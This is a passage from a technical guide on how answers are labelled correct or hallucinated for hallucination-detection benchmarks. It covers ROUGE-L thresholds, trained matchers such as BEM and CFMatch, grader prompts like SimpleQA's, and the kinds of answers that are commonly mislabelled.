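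AlignScore is a related score that estimates how consistent a generated text is with a reference text. It uses a smaller model, RoBERTa, trained on NLI, paraphrasing, fact verification, question answering, summarisation and other tasks. Santilli and colleagues group it with model graders because its developers trained it to judge consistency, but it still returns a number that needs a threshold, usually 0.5.

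In Santilli and colleagues' data, AlignScore did not depend on answer length and clearly separated correct answers from incorrect ones. That seems at odds with the result for T5-11B, but the conditions differed. Santilli and colleagues asked the model for "a single brief but complete sentence" and told annotators to accept extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction. The T5-11B study used an open-ended prompt, and many of its answers were much longer.

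### Thresholds in published papers

Kuhn and colleagues labelled an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, a rule that suited their setup. For TriviaQA, their prompt began with ten sample questions with answers as short as "Crawford" or "James Stewart". If the model went on to invent more questions, they cut off the extra text. Such short answers seldom exceed the length limit. A hand check of 200 answers supported the labels, more strongly on TriviaQA than on CoQA.

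They also checked whether a different labelling rule would change their conclusions. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.828 and 0.835 with ROUGE-L at 0.3 or 0.5, ROUGE-1 at 0.5 and exact match. On CoQA, it fell from 0.767 with ROUGE-L at 0.3 to 0.675 with exact match, and its lead over a simpler entropy measure shrank from 0.014 to 0.002. Semantic entropy still came first under every rule, which supports the comparison of these two related detectors on short answers but is little evidence about the longer answers of later chat models.

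Other researchers adopted similar rules with different scores and thresholds. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used two such rules in *INSIDE*, which proposed a detector based on hidden states. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) also studied hidden states. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) and *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) proposed measures of uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) compared many such measures.

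| Study | An answer is correct if | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | ROUGE-L is above 0.3 | the paper itself; Santilli and colleagues give 0.5 |
| Duan and colleagues | ROUGE-L or sentence-embedding similarity is above 0.5 | Valjakka and colleagues; Santilli and colleagues give only ROUGE-L |
| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L is above 0.5, or, as a separate measure, cosine similarity is above 0.9 | Valjakka and colleagues; Santilli and colleagues give the same thresholds |
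| Yin and colleagues | ROUGE-L is at least 0.5, with 0.3 and NLI entailment as further checks | Valjakka and colleagues |
| Qiu and Miikkulainen | ROUGE-L is above 0.3, or above a series of thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 | Valjakka and colleagues for 0.3; Santilli and colleagues for the series |
| Vashurin and colleagues | AlignScore reaches 0.5 | Santilli and colleagues |

As the first row shows, the threshold reported for a study can change when another paper cites it. Later papers also disagree about how Farquhar and colleagues labelled answers. That study used GPT-4 to label its sentence-length answers. Santilli and colleagues list it under both a model grader and SQuAD's token F1 with a threshold of 0.3, while *The Illusion of Progress* cites it as a precedent for ROUGE-L at 0.3. To reproduce an older result, it is safer to take the labelling rule from the original paper or its code than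 from a later summary.

Newer papers often use a model as the grader, as *DRIFT* and *OpenHalDet* did in 2026, but some still use word overlap. *When Answers Stray from Questions*, also from 2026, uses it for SQuAD. *The Illusion of Progress* reports ROUGE-L alongside a grader, partly so that readers can compare its results with earlier ones.

### How the best threshold moves

The best threshold for one set of answers can work poorly for another. Santilli and colleagues collected four human judgments for each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They then varied the threshold for each score and measured how well the resulting labels matched the human ones.

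For ROUGE-L F1 and SentenceBERT, the match depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied with the dataset and how verbose the answers were. ROUGE-L recall and AlignScore were much less sensitive.

For ROUGE-L F1, the length rule explains much of this. Suppose a model answers every question correctly in a sentence of 8 to 15 tokens. With one-word references, its scores fall from 0.22 to 0.125 as the answers get longer, so a threshold of 0.3 labels all of these correct answers hallucinated. If the references have five words and the answers contain them in full, the scores fall from 0.77 to 0.5, and the same threshold labels them all correct.

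A badly placed threshold can give nearly all answers the same label. Santilli and colleagues found thresholds at which, for this reason, the labels agreed with people no better than chance. Such labels also make a benchmark a weak test of detectors, because AUROC compares the answers labelled correct with those labelled hallucinated, and one group is tiny. When Mistral-7B answered the SQuAD questions without examples, a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 labelled 5.8% of the answers correct, or about 240 of 4,150. GPT-4o-mini labelled 25.3% of them correct. With the ROUGE-L labels, every comparison in the AUROC would involve one of those 240 answers, which are likely to be unusually short.

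Valjakka and colleagues looked for the best thresholds directly. For each of their three answering models, they tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one whose labels agreed best with the human labels:

| Score | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| NLI, from reference to answer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

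The ROUGE-L thresholds are far below the 0.3 and 0.5 used in the published papers. For a one-word reference, a threshold of 0.07 allows an answer of up to 27 tokens, and 0.03 allows up to 65. Mistral-7B gave longer answers than the other two models, so it needed the lowest threshold.

BERTScore's useful range is near the top of its scale. Santilli and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.8 for their own answers, also by matching human labels. A threshold of 0.5 would probably accept almost every answer as correct.

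The agreement measured at these thresholds is optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same answers they used to measure it. For a fairer test, they also chose each threshold on two-thirds of a model's answers and applied it to the rest. The thresholds hardly changed, so a few hundred human labels seem to be enough to find a stable threshold for one model and one prompt. A new model or prompt may need a new threshold, and therefore more of the human labels that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

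Even a well-chosen threshold leaves many labels wrong. A threshold low enough to accept long correct answers also accepts long wrong ones that share a word as common as "the" with the reference. If the reference is "the Battle of Hastings" and a wrong answer of 50 tokens shares only "the" with it, the ROUGE-L F1 is 2/54, or 0.037, which is high enough to count as correct at the best threshold for Mistral-7B.

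## Labelling with a model as grader

A person who has read the question knows that "Hastings" matters more than "the", and a language model can also learn to make this distinction. Some researchers train a small model on people's judgments of pairs of answers. Others prompt a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, to grade answers.

### Models trained to compare answers

BEM, short for BERT matching, is a model that Bulian and colleagues trained on their ratings of answer pairs. It takes the question, the reference and the model's answer, and returns the probability that the answer is good enough to replace the reference. The usual threshold for passing is 0.5.

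To create training pairs, Bulian and colleagues trained five small question-answering models, each on four-fifths of SQuAD, and had each one answer the questions it had not seen. If an answer differed from the reference, raters judged the pair. This gave 9,090 pairs. Another 8,565 pairs, with answers from three other systems, were used for development and testing. All of these systems copy a phrase from a Wikipedia passage, so their answers are short and contain no invented details.

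On answers from one system, giving BEM the question as well as the two answers slightly raised its agreement with the raters, from 89.3% to 90.7% of pairs. Adding the Wikipedia passage lowered agreement to 89.5%. Bulian and colleagues found that only 2–3% of pairs require a close look at the passage, which is long and mostly irrelevant.

On the test pairs, BEM did better than the older scores, and its threshold hardly needed tuning:

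| Labeller | Accuracy with a threshold of 0.5 | Accuracy with a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% | no threshold |
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% |

The 54.7% figure for exact match is lower than it would be on a full dataset because Bulian and colleagues had removed all answers identical to a reference. Exact match therefore rejected every pair, and 54.7% is the share that the raters also rejected.

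BEM also depends less than token F1 on a complete list of references. For the weakest of the three systems, using one reference instead of all of them lowered the average token F1 by 7.5 points and the share of answers BEM accepted by 4.2 points. With all the references, BEM was slightly too lenient, accepting 84.6% of that system's answers when people accepted 83.3%.

Bulian and colleagues also checked 300 answers to NQ-Open questions by hand and agreed with BEM on 87% of them. The system that produced these answers also copied them from passages. They warn that a model writing freely may add a middle name or a more precise date, and that BEM generally accepts such additions. BEM would therefore probably accept "1 October 1998" in the BSkyB example whether or not the day was right.

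Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *CFMatch*, argue that training BEM on a single dataset does not prepare it for other kinds of questions. They tested it on ROPES, a reading-comprehension dataset in which many questions have two possible answers, such as "more" and "less". FLAN-T5 XL, an open model from Google, answered 1,688 of them, and the researchers marked the answers by hand. BEM's labels differed from theirs on 702 answers, or 42%. It treated "more" and "less" as equivalent, and also "Wednesday" and "Thursday".

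Token F1 with a threshold of 0.5 disagreed on only 51. ROPES suits token F1 unusually well, because "more" and "less" share no words and the answers are too short for a length penalty. But BEM's errors also matter for hallucination benchmarks, where a wrong answer is often of the right type, such as the wrong day or city.

To get broader training data, Li, Mondal and colleagues adapted rules from human quiz competitions, including the television show *Jeopardy!*. The rules cover cases that a definition can leave open. For example, if the reference answer for the Eiffel Tower's location is "France", "Europe" is too vague. If the reference date is "2009", "August 3, 2009" is acceptable.

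The researchers had GPT-4 write and label examples of each rule. GPT-4 often got the labels for numbers wrong, for example by treating "2008-2010" and "2010" as equivalent. GPT-4 then reviewed its own labels, but when the researchers checked 300 more examples, mostly about numbers, they still had to revise 180. They added the resulting 3,989 examples to the SQuAD and ROPES pairs.

CFMatch is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Its inputs are the words of the question and both answers, plus token F1, precision and recall. The classifier is smaller than 1 MB and labelled about 10,000 answers in 14 seconds, whereas a BERT model took ten minutes on a graphics processor.

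The broader data had limited benefit. On 371 disputed *Jeopardy!* answers, CFMatch agreed with the experts on 36.4%, and a BERT model retrained on Bulian and colleagues' data agreed on 27.5%. Marking every answer correct would have agreed with the experts on 68%. These were very hard cases, in which the show's first ruling had been overturned, so the result is weak evidence about performance on ordinary trivia.

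The NQ-Open results are more worrying. The retrained BERT model accepted 82.8% of LLaMA 2 7B's answers, and CFMatch accepted 51.6%. In *The Illusion of Progress*, GPT-4o-mini accepted at most 43.2% of the NQ-Open answers by the newer Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts differed, but the BERT figure is almost certainly far too high. A likely reason is that LLaMA 2 wrote free-form answers, while the BERT model had learned from short phrases copied out of passages.

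Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) created the TruthfulQA dataset and fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to predict whether people would call an answer to one of its questions true. This model, GPT-judge, takes the question and the answer as input, but not the reference answers. They trained it on true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, so it is of little use for other datasets.

### The parts of a grader prompt

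A general-purpose model can grade answers without task-specific training, but its prompt has to explain the task. A full prompt has seven parts: the question, the reference answers, the answer to be graded, a definition of the criterion, worked examples, the permitted labels and the output format. Published prompts often omit some of these.

The grading prompt in *The Illusion of Progress* doesn't define its labels. It begins with "Answer the following question as briefly as possible", as do the study's prompts for the answering models. Four worked examples follow, each with a question, a "ground truth", a model's answer and a label. One example is correct, one is incorrect and two are refusals. GPT-4o-mini has to infer from these examples that it should grade the last answer instead of answering the question.

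The examples also don't make clear how to grade an answer when there are several references. One question asks for a young guitarist who played with Buddy Guy, and the ground truth is "Quinn Sullivan, Eric Gales". The question seems to call for one name, so either should be enough. But the model's answer in the example is a third guitarist, which is wrong either way, so the example doesn't show whether an answer has to give both names.

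In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025), the grader is prompted to check whether the response matches the reference in meaning if the question has one correct answer. If several answers are valid, the grader also has to check the response against a supporting passage, which works only when the dataset includes such passages.

Papers code their labels in opposite ways. In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, "yes" means that the response contains a factual mistake. In Farquhar and colleagues' study, GPT-4 decides whether two answers mean the same, so "yes" marks a correct answer. Deng and colleagues use 1 for a truthful answer, while Valjakka and colleagues use 1 for a hallucinated one. Labels from different papers need converting to the same coding before they are merged, because reversing the labels turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2.

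The table below compares the grading instructions in several studies. The row for Deng and colleagues gives their labelling rule, not the text of a prompt.

| Study | What decides the label | Labels | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | whether the answer means the same as the expected one | yes, no | no separate label |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | four worked examples | correct, incorrect, refuse | separate, then counted as hallucinated |
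| *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* | whether the response contains a factual mistake | yes, no | no separate label |
| Valjakka and colleagues, factual-correctness prompt | whether any claim contradicts the reference or is specific and false | 1, 0 | not hallucinated |
| Deng and colleagues | whether the answer aligns with the reference | truthful, hallucinated | truthful |

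Deng and colleagues use two criteria. They label answers by whether they align with the reference, but they define the detector's goal as approving any answer that does not contradict the truth. "A large city in Europe" neither aligns with "Paris" nor contradicts it, so a detector that approves this answer meets the stated goal but may lose points under the labelling rule.

### The SimpleQA grader

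OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 with a grader prompt that labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Researchers have since shown which of the prompt's instructions cause problems.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that the grader labelled inconsistently. They collected answers from several models and had the grader label each one ten times at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Then they read the answers whose ten labels varied most.

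Some of these answers were correct but included unnecessary detail. One named the right governor of Assam but also gave his full term of office, which ran past the dates in the question. Others were close to the right number. For example, the reference answer was that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars per hour, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour.

Some answers were also hard for the grader to classify as attempts or refusals. When asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show gives no exact number but that he had been there for a very long time. The reference answer is 7. The reply gives no number, so it could count as a refusal, but its claim that the show gives none is false if the reference is right.

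The original prompt required numbers to match the reference to its last significant figure. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an explicit range for each question. For example, the reference for the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and the grader accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. The tolerance is now set in the dataset, where everyone can see it, instead of being left to the grader. On the same 1,073 questions, adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. Haas and colleagues also revised the prompt's guidance on hedged answers and refusals.

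The label "not attempted" causes a different problem in *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark modelled on SimpleQA. With the original prompt, the grader gave this label to irrelevant answers, text that broke down into nonsense and false refusals, all of which the researchers wanted to count as incorrect. After they added an example of each to the prompt, the grader's agreement with experts on which answers were incorrect and which were not attempted rose from 75.3% to 97.6% on outputs from one Korean model.

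That is a large gain for three examples, though it comes from a single model's outputs. The gain matters for detector benchmarks that leave out refusals, because a grader that applies the "not attempted" label too readily removes wrong answers from the test, including the strangest ones, which a detector might catch easily.

### Wording the criterion

In the prompts of Valjakka and colleagues, only a few words separate the two main criteria, faithfulness and factual correctness. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer", and includes the instruction "Do not use external knowledge." Under the factual-correctness prompt, the grader looks for claims that the reference explicitly contradicts, that contradict each other, or that are false in a specific detail. This prompt also specifies that being absent from the reference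 "is NOT the same as" being contradicted by it.

The factual-correctness prompt is also much longer. It includes a decision tree whose first steps are to check whether the answer matches the reference and then whether it adds anything false. So any difference in the labels could come from the criterion or from the extra structure. To separate these effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote two more prompts, a structured one for faithfulness and a short one for factual correctness, and had GPT-5-mini grade the same 900 answers with all four.

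| What stayed the same | What changed | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| short format | criterion | 29.6% |
| structured format | criterion | 34.2% |
| factual correctness | format | 4.3% |
| reference faithfulness | format | 9.9% |

The criterion accounted for most of the difference in how closely the labels matched human ones. The short factual-correctness prompt defines a hallucination in two sentences, and its labels were nearly as close to the human ones as those from the decision tree. A benchmark builder can therefore get most of the benefit by stating in one sentence that true additions are acceptable.

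The structured faithfulness prompt produced labels further from the human labels, which followed factual correctness, than the short prompt did. It gave 317 false positives, compared with 266 for the short prompt. Its decision tree includes a question specifically about added claims, which may have made the grader more likely to flag them.

With the short prompts, switching the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness cut the false positives from 266 to 60 but raised the false negatives from 13 to 67. To reject "Paris, founded in 1887", the grader now has to detect that the date is wrong. Without a search tool, it can rely only on what it learned in training, so it will often miss false details about obscure people and places.

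Valjakka and colleagues also tried an extended prompt, which included a rule that any confident and specific answer is a hallucination when the reference is something like "Unknown". The extended prompt was not consistently better than the simpler factual-correctness prompt.

### How graders go wrong

Papers that use graders often cite *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), sometimes for different points. *The Illusion of Progress* cites it as evidence that graders agree strongly with people on question answering. Valjakka and colleagues cite it as evidence that a grader's reliability depends on the model and the prompt. Both claims can be true, but the first is not a reason to trust a new grader with a new prompt.

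A grader's judgement can conflict with the reference answers. *CFMatch* gives the example of a question about when the Golden State Warriors won the NBA championship. The reference answers are 2015 and 2017, and a model answers 2022, which is also correct. The rules of Li, Mondal and colleagues accept this answer, but a grader that uses only the references has to reject it. A grader needs outside knowledge to judge the answer correctly, but if it is allowed to overrule the references, it can also do so by mistake.

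Telling the grader to ignore outside knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, so the instruction may not fully work. Benchmark builders can test this by replacing some references with plausible wrong answers. A grader that follows the references should then reject the true answers it accepted before. If it still accepts any of them, it is using its own knowledge.

Following the reference is also a mistake when the reference is wrong. Haas and colleagues found enough wrong references in SimpleQA to make correcting them a separate stage of their work. At that stage they removed 101 of 1,218 questions, either because the question was ambiguous or because sources gave different answers.

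Graders can also be too lenient. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, Llama-3-8B with the factual-correctness prompt missed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinated answers. It had passed a test of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a false detail added, but Mistral's answers were longer and more realistic, with false details among plausible sentences.

The study doesn't show whether the fluency of these answers caused the grading errors. Testing that would take pairs of answers with the same claims, one well written and one badly written. Llama-3-8B may instead not have known that the details were false. The Korean results also show a grader being too lenient towards text that was not fluent at all.

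A model may also grade its own answers too leniently, perhaps because the same false information affects both its answers and its grading. Valjakka and colleagues had two models grade their own answers and other models' answers. The table gives the share of hallucinated answers that each grader missed with the factual-correctness prompt, calculated from the study's error counts. Qwen2.5-7B wrote none of the answers.

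| Grader | Answers by Llama-3-8B | Answers by Gemma-2-9B | Answers by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% (its own) | 51% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 33% (its own) | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 31% | 34% |

Gemma's errors follow the same pattern as Qwen's, so there is no sign that Gemma favoured its own answers. The evidence is less clear for Llama, which missed more of its own hallucinations than of Gemma's, while the other two graders missed fewer. However, Llama missed even more of Mistral's, which self-preference can't explain. Each cell is based on 114 to 153 answers, and Valjakka and colleagues draw no conclusion about self-grading from them.

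Some labels are lost after grading because software can't find them in the grader's reply. This happens when the grader adds an explanation or breaks the required format. Valjakka and colleagues asked for JSON, a strict format for structured data. They used software to repair faulty replies and excluded only those it couldn't repair.

Dropping faulty replies can bias a benchmark, because they are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and the software can't read 60 of the grader's replies, 50 of them about hallucinated answers. Dropping those 60 leaves 350 hallucinated answers out of 940, or 37% instead of 40%. If long, rambling answers lead to faulty replies and also receive high scores from a detector, the benchmark also loses the cases that this detector handles best.

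Even a valid reply may change when the grader is run again. Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini twice on the same answers with the same factual-correctness prompt. On the 300 answers by Llama-3-8B, the first run had 15 false positives and 21 false negatives, and the second had 13 and 15, so at least eight labels changed between the runs.

Companies also update or withdraw the models behind their services. Valjakka and colleagues note that their results might not carry over if the provider changes the model version, among other reasons. GPT-judge is an extreme case because OpenAI has shut down the GPT-3 models it was built on. Researchers can still train a replacement on the same data, but its labels won't exactly match those of the original.

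### Choosing a grader

A more capable model is not necessarily a better grader. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both among the strongest models in the study by Valjakka and colleagues, but with the same faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 produced 381 false positives on the 900 answers and Claude produced 84. Claude seems to have applied the instruction about unsupported claims less strictly, which happened to bring its labels closer to factual correctness. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 produced 76 false positives and Claude produced 54, so the choice of model matters much less when the prompt states the criterion clearly.

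Capability still matters for factual correctness, because the grader has to recognise false details. The three small open models generally did worse than the commercial ones with the prompt for judging factual correctness. A small model is easier to justify when the answers are short and the grader only has to compare meanings. Researchers can also store the exact model and run it again years later.

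Only a grader that checks factual correctness should use outside knowledge, and a search tool would make it less dependent on its memory. The prompt should specify what the grader does when its evidence conflicts with the reference. For example, the grader could give these cases a separate label so that a person can review them. The review would catch both wrong references and grader mistakes, and there should be few enough cases to read.

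Taking a majority vote among several graders reduces random errors. If three graders are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But graders with the same prompt are unlikely to make independent errors. With the faithfulness prompt, all seven graders in the study by Valjakka and colleagues made more false positives than false negatives for each of the three answering models. A vote among them would keep most of the errors that come from the prompt.

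Running one grader several times has the same limit. The ten labels Haas and colleagues collected for each answer were good for finding unclear instructions, because an unstable label often points to a case the prompt doesn't cover. But repeated labels can't reveal an answer the grader gets wrong every time. It is probably better to spend the same money on two graders from different companies and have a person read the answers they label differently.

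Before labelling, researchers should fix the model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings, how the prompt lists multiple references, and the rule for replies that the software can't read. They should tune the prompt on answers outside the benchmark and without looking at any detector's score. Otherwise, they could end up choosing the wording that makes their own detector look best.

The published release should include all of this, along with every answer and the grader's raw reply to it. Other researchers can then use the raw replies to apply a different rule for refusals or formatting errors without paying for the grading again, and use the answers to run a new grader after the original is withdrawn.

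## Answers that tend to get the wrong label

Formulas and graders tend to mislabel the same few kinds of answer. Each kind has recognizable signs in the data, so someone who knows these signs can look for mislabelled answers without reading every one. In the examples below, the right label depends on whether the answer is factually correct, and the ROUGE-L figures are F1 scores calculated from the wording shown.

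### Correct answers in other words

*The Illusion of Progress* includes a question about one element that a topographic map shows, with "Relief" as the reference answer. "Elevation" is also correct, but ROUGE-L labels it as hallucinated because it shares no word with the reference. An embedding score would be higher, though perhaps not high enough to pass. A grader that sees the question will probably accept the answer.

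A topographic map also shows rivers, so "Rivers" would be an equally correct answer to this question. But even a judge that compared meanings perfectly would reject it, because it doesn't mean the same as "Relief".

Names cause similar errors. For the question of who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*, Li, Mondal and colleagues accept "Katherine Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew". Only the surname matches, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.4, so the answer is labelled correct at a threshold of 0.3 but hallucinated at 0.5. They reject "Department of Mobile Vehicles" as an expansion of "DMV", the American licensing office. Compared with "DMV", both that expansion and the correct one, "Department of Motor Vehicles", have a ROUGE-L score of 0.

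An older audit of NQ-Open shows how common such cases are. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) collected 1,490 different answers to 301 questions from 12 systems. Two of the researchers judged each answer using a search engine, and a third settled their disagreements. They found that 493 answers, about a third of the total, were correct but did not exactly match any reference. More than half of these meant the same as a reference, like "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Current chat models write differently from those systems, so the proportions have probably changed.

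### Dates, numbers and units

In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the reference answer for a video game's release date is "8 September 2010", and a model correctly answers "September 8, 2010". Two of the three tokens are in the same order in both versions, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.67. The wrong date "8 September 2011" also scores 0.67, so no threshold can accept the correct answer and reject the wrong one. The paper reports that BERTScore and a GPT-3.5 grader rarely misjudged reordered dates, but this doesn't mean BERTScore would reject the wrong year.

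A difference in units can remove the overlap altogether. In an example from Bulian and colleagues about a predicted rise in sea level, the reference is "50–140 cm" and the answer is "0.5–1.4 m". The two are equal, but their word-overlap score is 0. A short script that converts dates and units to a standard form before the comparison would fix both problems.

Approximate numbers are harder, because someone has to decide how close is close enough. Haas and colleagues sorted 201 numeric references in SimpleQA by how much error to allow:

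| Allowed error | References | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| none | 89 | small counts and fixed values |
| about 1% | 84 | medium-sized measurements and counts |
| about 5% | 12 | very large quantities |
| not applicable | 16 | codes, identifiers and data errors |

A range can also be too wide. One question asks for "the exact number of visitors" to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, but the accepted range is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so an answer can be wrong by 100,000 visitors and still pass. Under factual correctness, labelling that answer correct is a false negative.

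### More or less detail than the reference

Extra detail is the typical reason correct answers get labelled as hallucinated. In an example from the annotation guide of Valjakka and colleagues, the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day and the reference is "Blue". The answer adds that the shade is called cerulean, and the guide counts it as correct. ROUGE-L gives it only 0.25 because of the length penalty, and a grader with a faithfulness prompt has to reject it too.

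To test whether the additions caused the false positives, Valjakka and colleagues also removed them from a set of answers and graded those answers again with the faithfulness prompt. The false-positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, as 45 wrong labels became right and 4 right ones became wrong. The additions therefore caused more than half of the false positives in that set.

An answer can also contain less detail than the reference and still be complete. In an example from Li, Mondal and colleagues, the question is "What year did World War II end?", the reference is "Sep 2, 1945" and the answer is "1945". Haas and colleagues corrected reference dates in SimpleQA that were more specific than the question, and others that were not specific enough. They also prompt the grader to require only what the question asks for, so "San Francisco" passes when the reference is "San Francisco, California".

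Kamalloo and colleagues treat "1524" and "the 16th century" as equivalent. When labels measure factual correctness, though, it matters which one is the reference. If the reference is "1524", the answer "the 16th century" contains nothing false. If the reference is "the 16th century", the answer "1524" still needs checking, because "1525" would fit the reference equally well.

### Correct answers missing from the list

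The NQ-Open question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?" has "Peking" as a reference but not "Jicheng", a much older name. "Jicheng" is also correct, but it isn't a paraphrase of "Peking". Its ROUGE-L score is 0, and an embedding score can't be used to distinguish an old name for the same city from the name of another Chinese city. A grader needs outside knowledge to accept "Jicheng", and Kamalloo and colleagues report that the existing automatic methods failed to accept it.

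In the data, this error often looks like several models making the same mistake. Their agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right, since models share misconceptions, but it is a good reason to look the answer up. Kamalloo and colleagues added every answer they accepted to the reference list. The longer list helps when a later model gives one of those answers, but not when it gives a correct name that is still missing from the list.

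### Near misses and negation

A wrong answer can share most of its words with the reference. In the *Grey's Anatomy* example from *The Illusion of Progress*, "23 episodes" scores exactly 0.5 against "24 episodes". Chen and colleagues accept only scores above 0.5, so their rule rightly labels the answer hallucinated, but Yin and colleagues also accept a score of exactly 0.5, so theirs labels it correct. With a threshold of 0.3, both rules would label it correct.

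If the model had answered just "23", ROUGE-L would have scored it 0. Embedding scores also tend to accept "23 episodes", and BEM matched "Wednesday" with "Thursday", but a prompted grader should detect the difference.

Cleaning up the text before comparing it can raise a wrong answer's score. Li, Mondal and colleagues give the example of a question about which group is more likely to suffer brain damage, with the reference "group A" and the wrong answer "group B". SQuAD's token F1 ignores capitals and drops the article "a", so it reduces the reference to "group". This removes the word that identifies the correct group and raises the wrong answer's score from 0.5 to 0.67.

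Negation can make a wrong answer score high or a correct answer score low. Bulian and colleagues include a question about the commonly believed relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and an answer that leaves out "not" scores 0.91 even though it states the opposite. Their question about whether Nikola Tesla graduated has the reference "no", and the correct answer "He never graduated from the university" scores 0. A grader is much better suited to these cases than a formula.

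False negatives of this kind are easy to overlook when the length penalty produces many more false positives, but they are easier to see when answers are short. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that when Llama-3.1-8B answered SQuAD questions with example answers in the prompt, ROUGE-L accepted 22.0% of its answers and GPT-4o-mini accepted 18.3%. ROUGE-L therefore accepted at least 150 answers that GPT-4o-mini rejected. These were probably near misses, though GPT-4o-mini may have misjudged some of them.

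### False details and several guesses

The answer "Paris, founded in 1887" scores 0.4 with ROUGE-L, so it passes a threshold of 0.3 despite the false date. A grader may catch the error if it checks the date. But under the SimpleQA prompt as revised by Haas and colleagues, the grader is supposed to disregard additions that don't contradict the reference, even if they are false.

Kamalloo and colleagues found a related problem with long answers by InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People rejected 86 of its answers to the 301 questions, and 47 of those contained information that the researchers couldn't trace to any evidence. As a grader, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, while BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. The answers looked authoritative and detailed, and the weaker graders had no way to check them.

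Answers that contain several guesses are also hard to label. The SimpleQA prompt includes the question "What are the names of Barack Obama's children?", with the reference "Malia and Sasha". One sample answer lists "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia" and expresses uncertainty about which is right. The prompt labels this "not attempted". Under factual correctness it isn't a hallucination, because one of the options is true and the others are given only as possibilities.

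The full answer has a ROUGE-L F1 score of 0.26, so a threshold of 0.3 rejects it. Without the closing admission of doubt, the same guesses score 0.33 and pass. ROUGE-L recall accepts both versions. An answer that names "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as the children makes a false claim, and the prompt labels it incorrect, but its ROUGE-L F1 score is 0.57, the highest of the three.

### Partial answers

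Some answers are true but leave out part of what the question asked for. The questions below come from Haas and colleagues, except the one about the Brontës. The partial answers are illustrations, except "Malia", which is in the grader prompt.

| Question | Reference | Partial answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the names of Barack Obama's children? | Malia and Sasha | "Malia." | 0.50 |
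| Who were the three Brontë sisters? | Charlotte, Emily and Anne | "Charlotte and Emily." | 0.57 |
| Which drummer opened a Wahoo's Fish Taco restaurant in Norco in 2004? | Travis Barker | "Barker." | 0.67 |
| On what day, month, and year was Mohammed Racim born? | June 24, 1896 | "1896." | 0.50 |
| In which season and episode of *South Park* does Randy become a school chef? | Season 14, "Crème Fraîche" | "Season 14." | 0.67 |

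All five answers pass a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3. If the score has to be above 0.5, only "Malia" and "1896" fail. This split depends more on word counts than on what the answers leave out. "Season 14" omits half of what the question asked for but scores the same as "Barker", which most people would accept.

The labeller needs the question to tell whether an answer is missing anything important. A surname is enough when it identifies the person, but another SimpleQA question asks for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán. The reference is "Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo", and the answer "Guzmán" would only repeat part of the question. Similarly, "1896" would be complete if its question had asked for the year of birth.

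Under factual correctness, an omission isn't a hallucination, but an incomplete list can imply that it is complete. Someone who asks for the names of Obama's children and hears only "Malia" will conclude that he has one child. The SimpleQA prompt labels this answer incorrect. If the model instead says that one child is Malia and that it isn't sure about the other, the label is "not attempted". The formula for factual correctness doesn't specify whether an implied claim counts, so the annotation guide has to specify this.

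There are four main policies for labelling partial answers:

- A strict policy labels them hallucinated. This suits questions where a missing item makes the answer useless, but it asks detectors to flag statements that may be entirely true.
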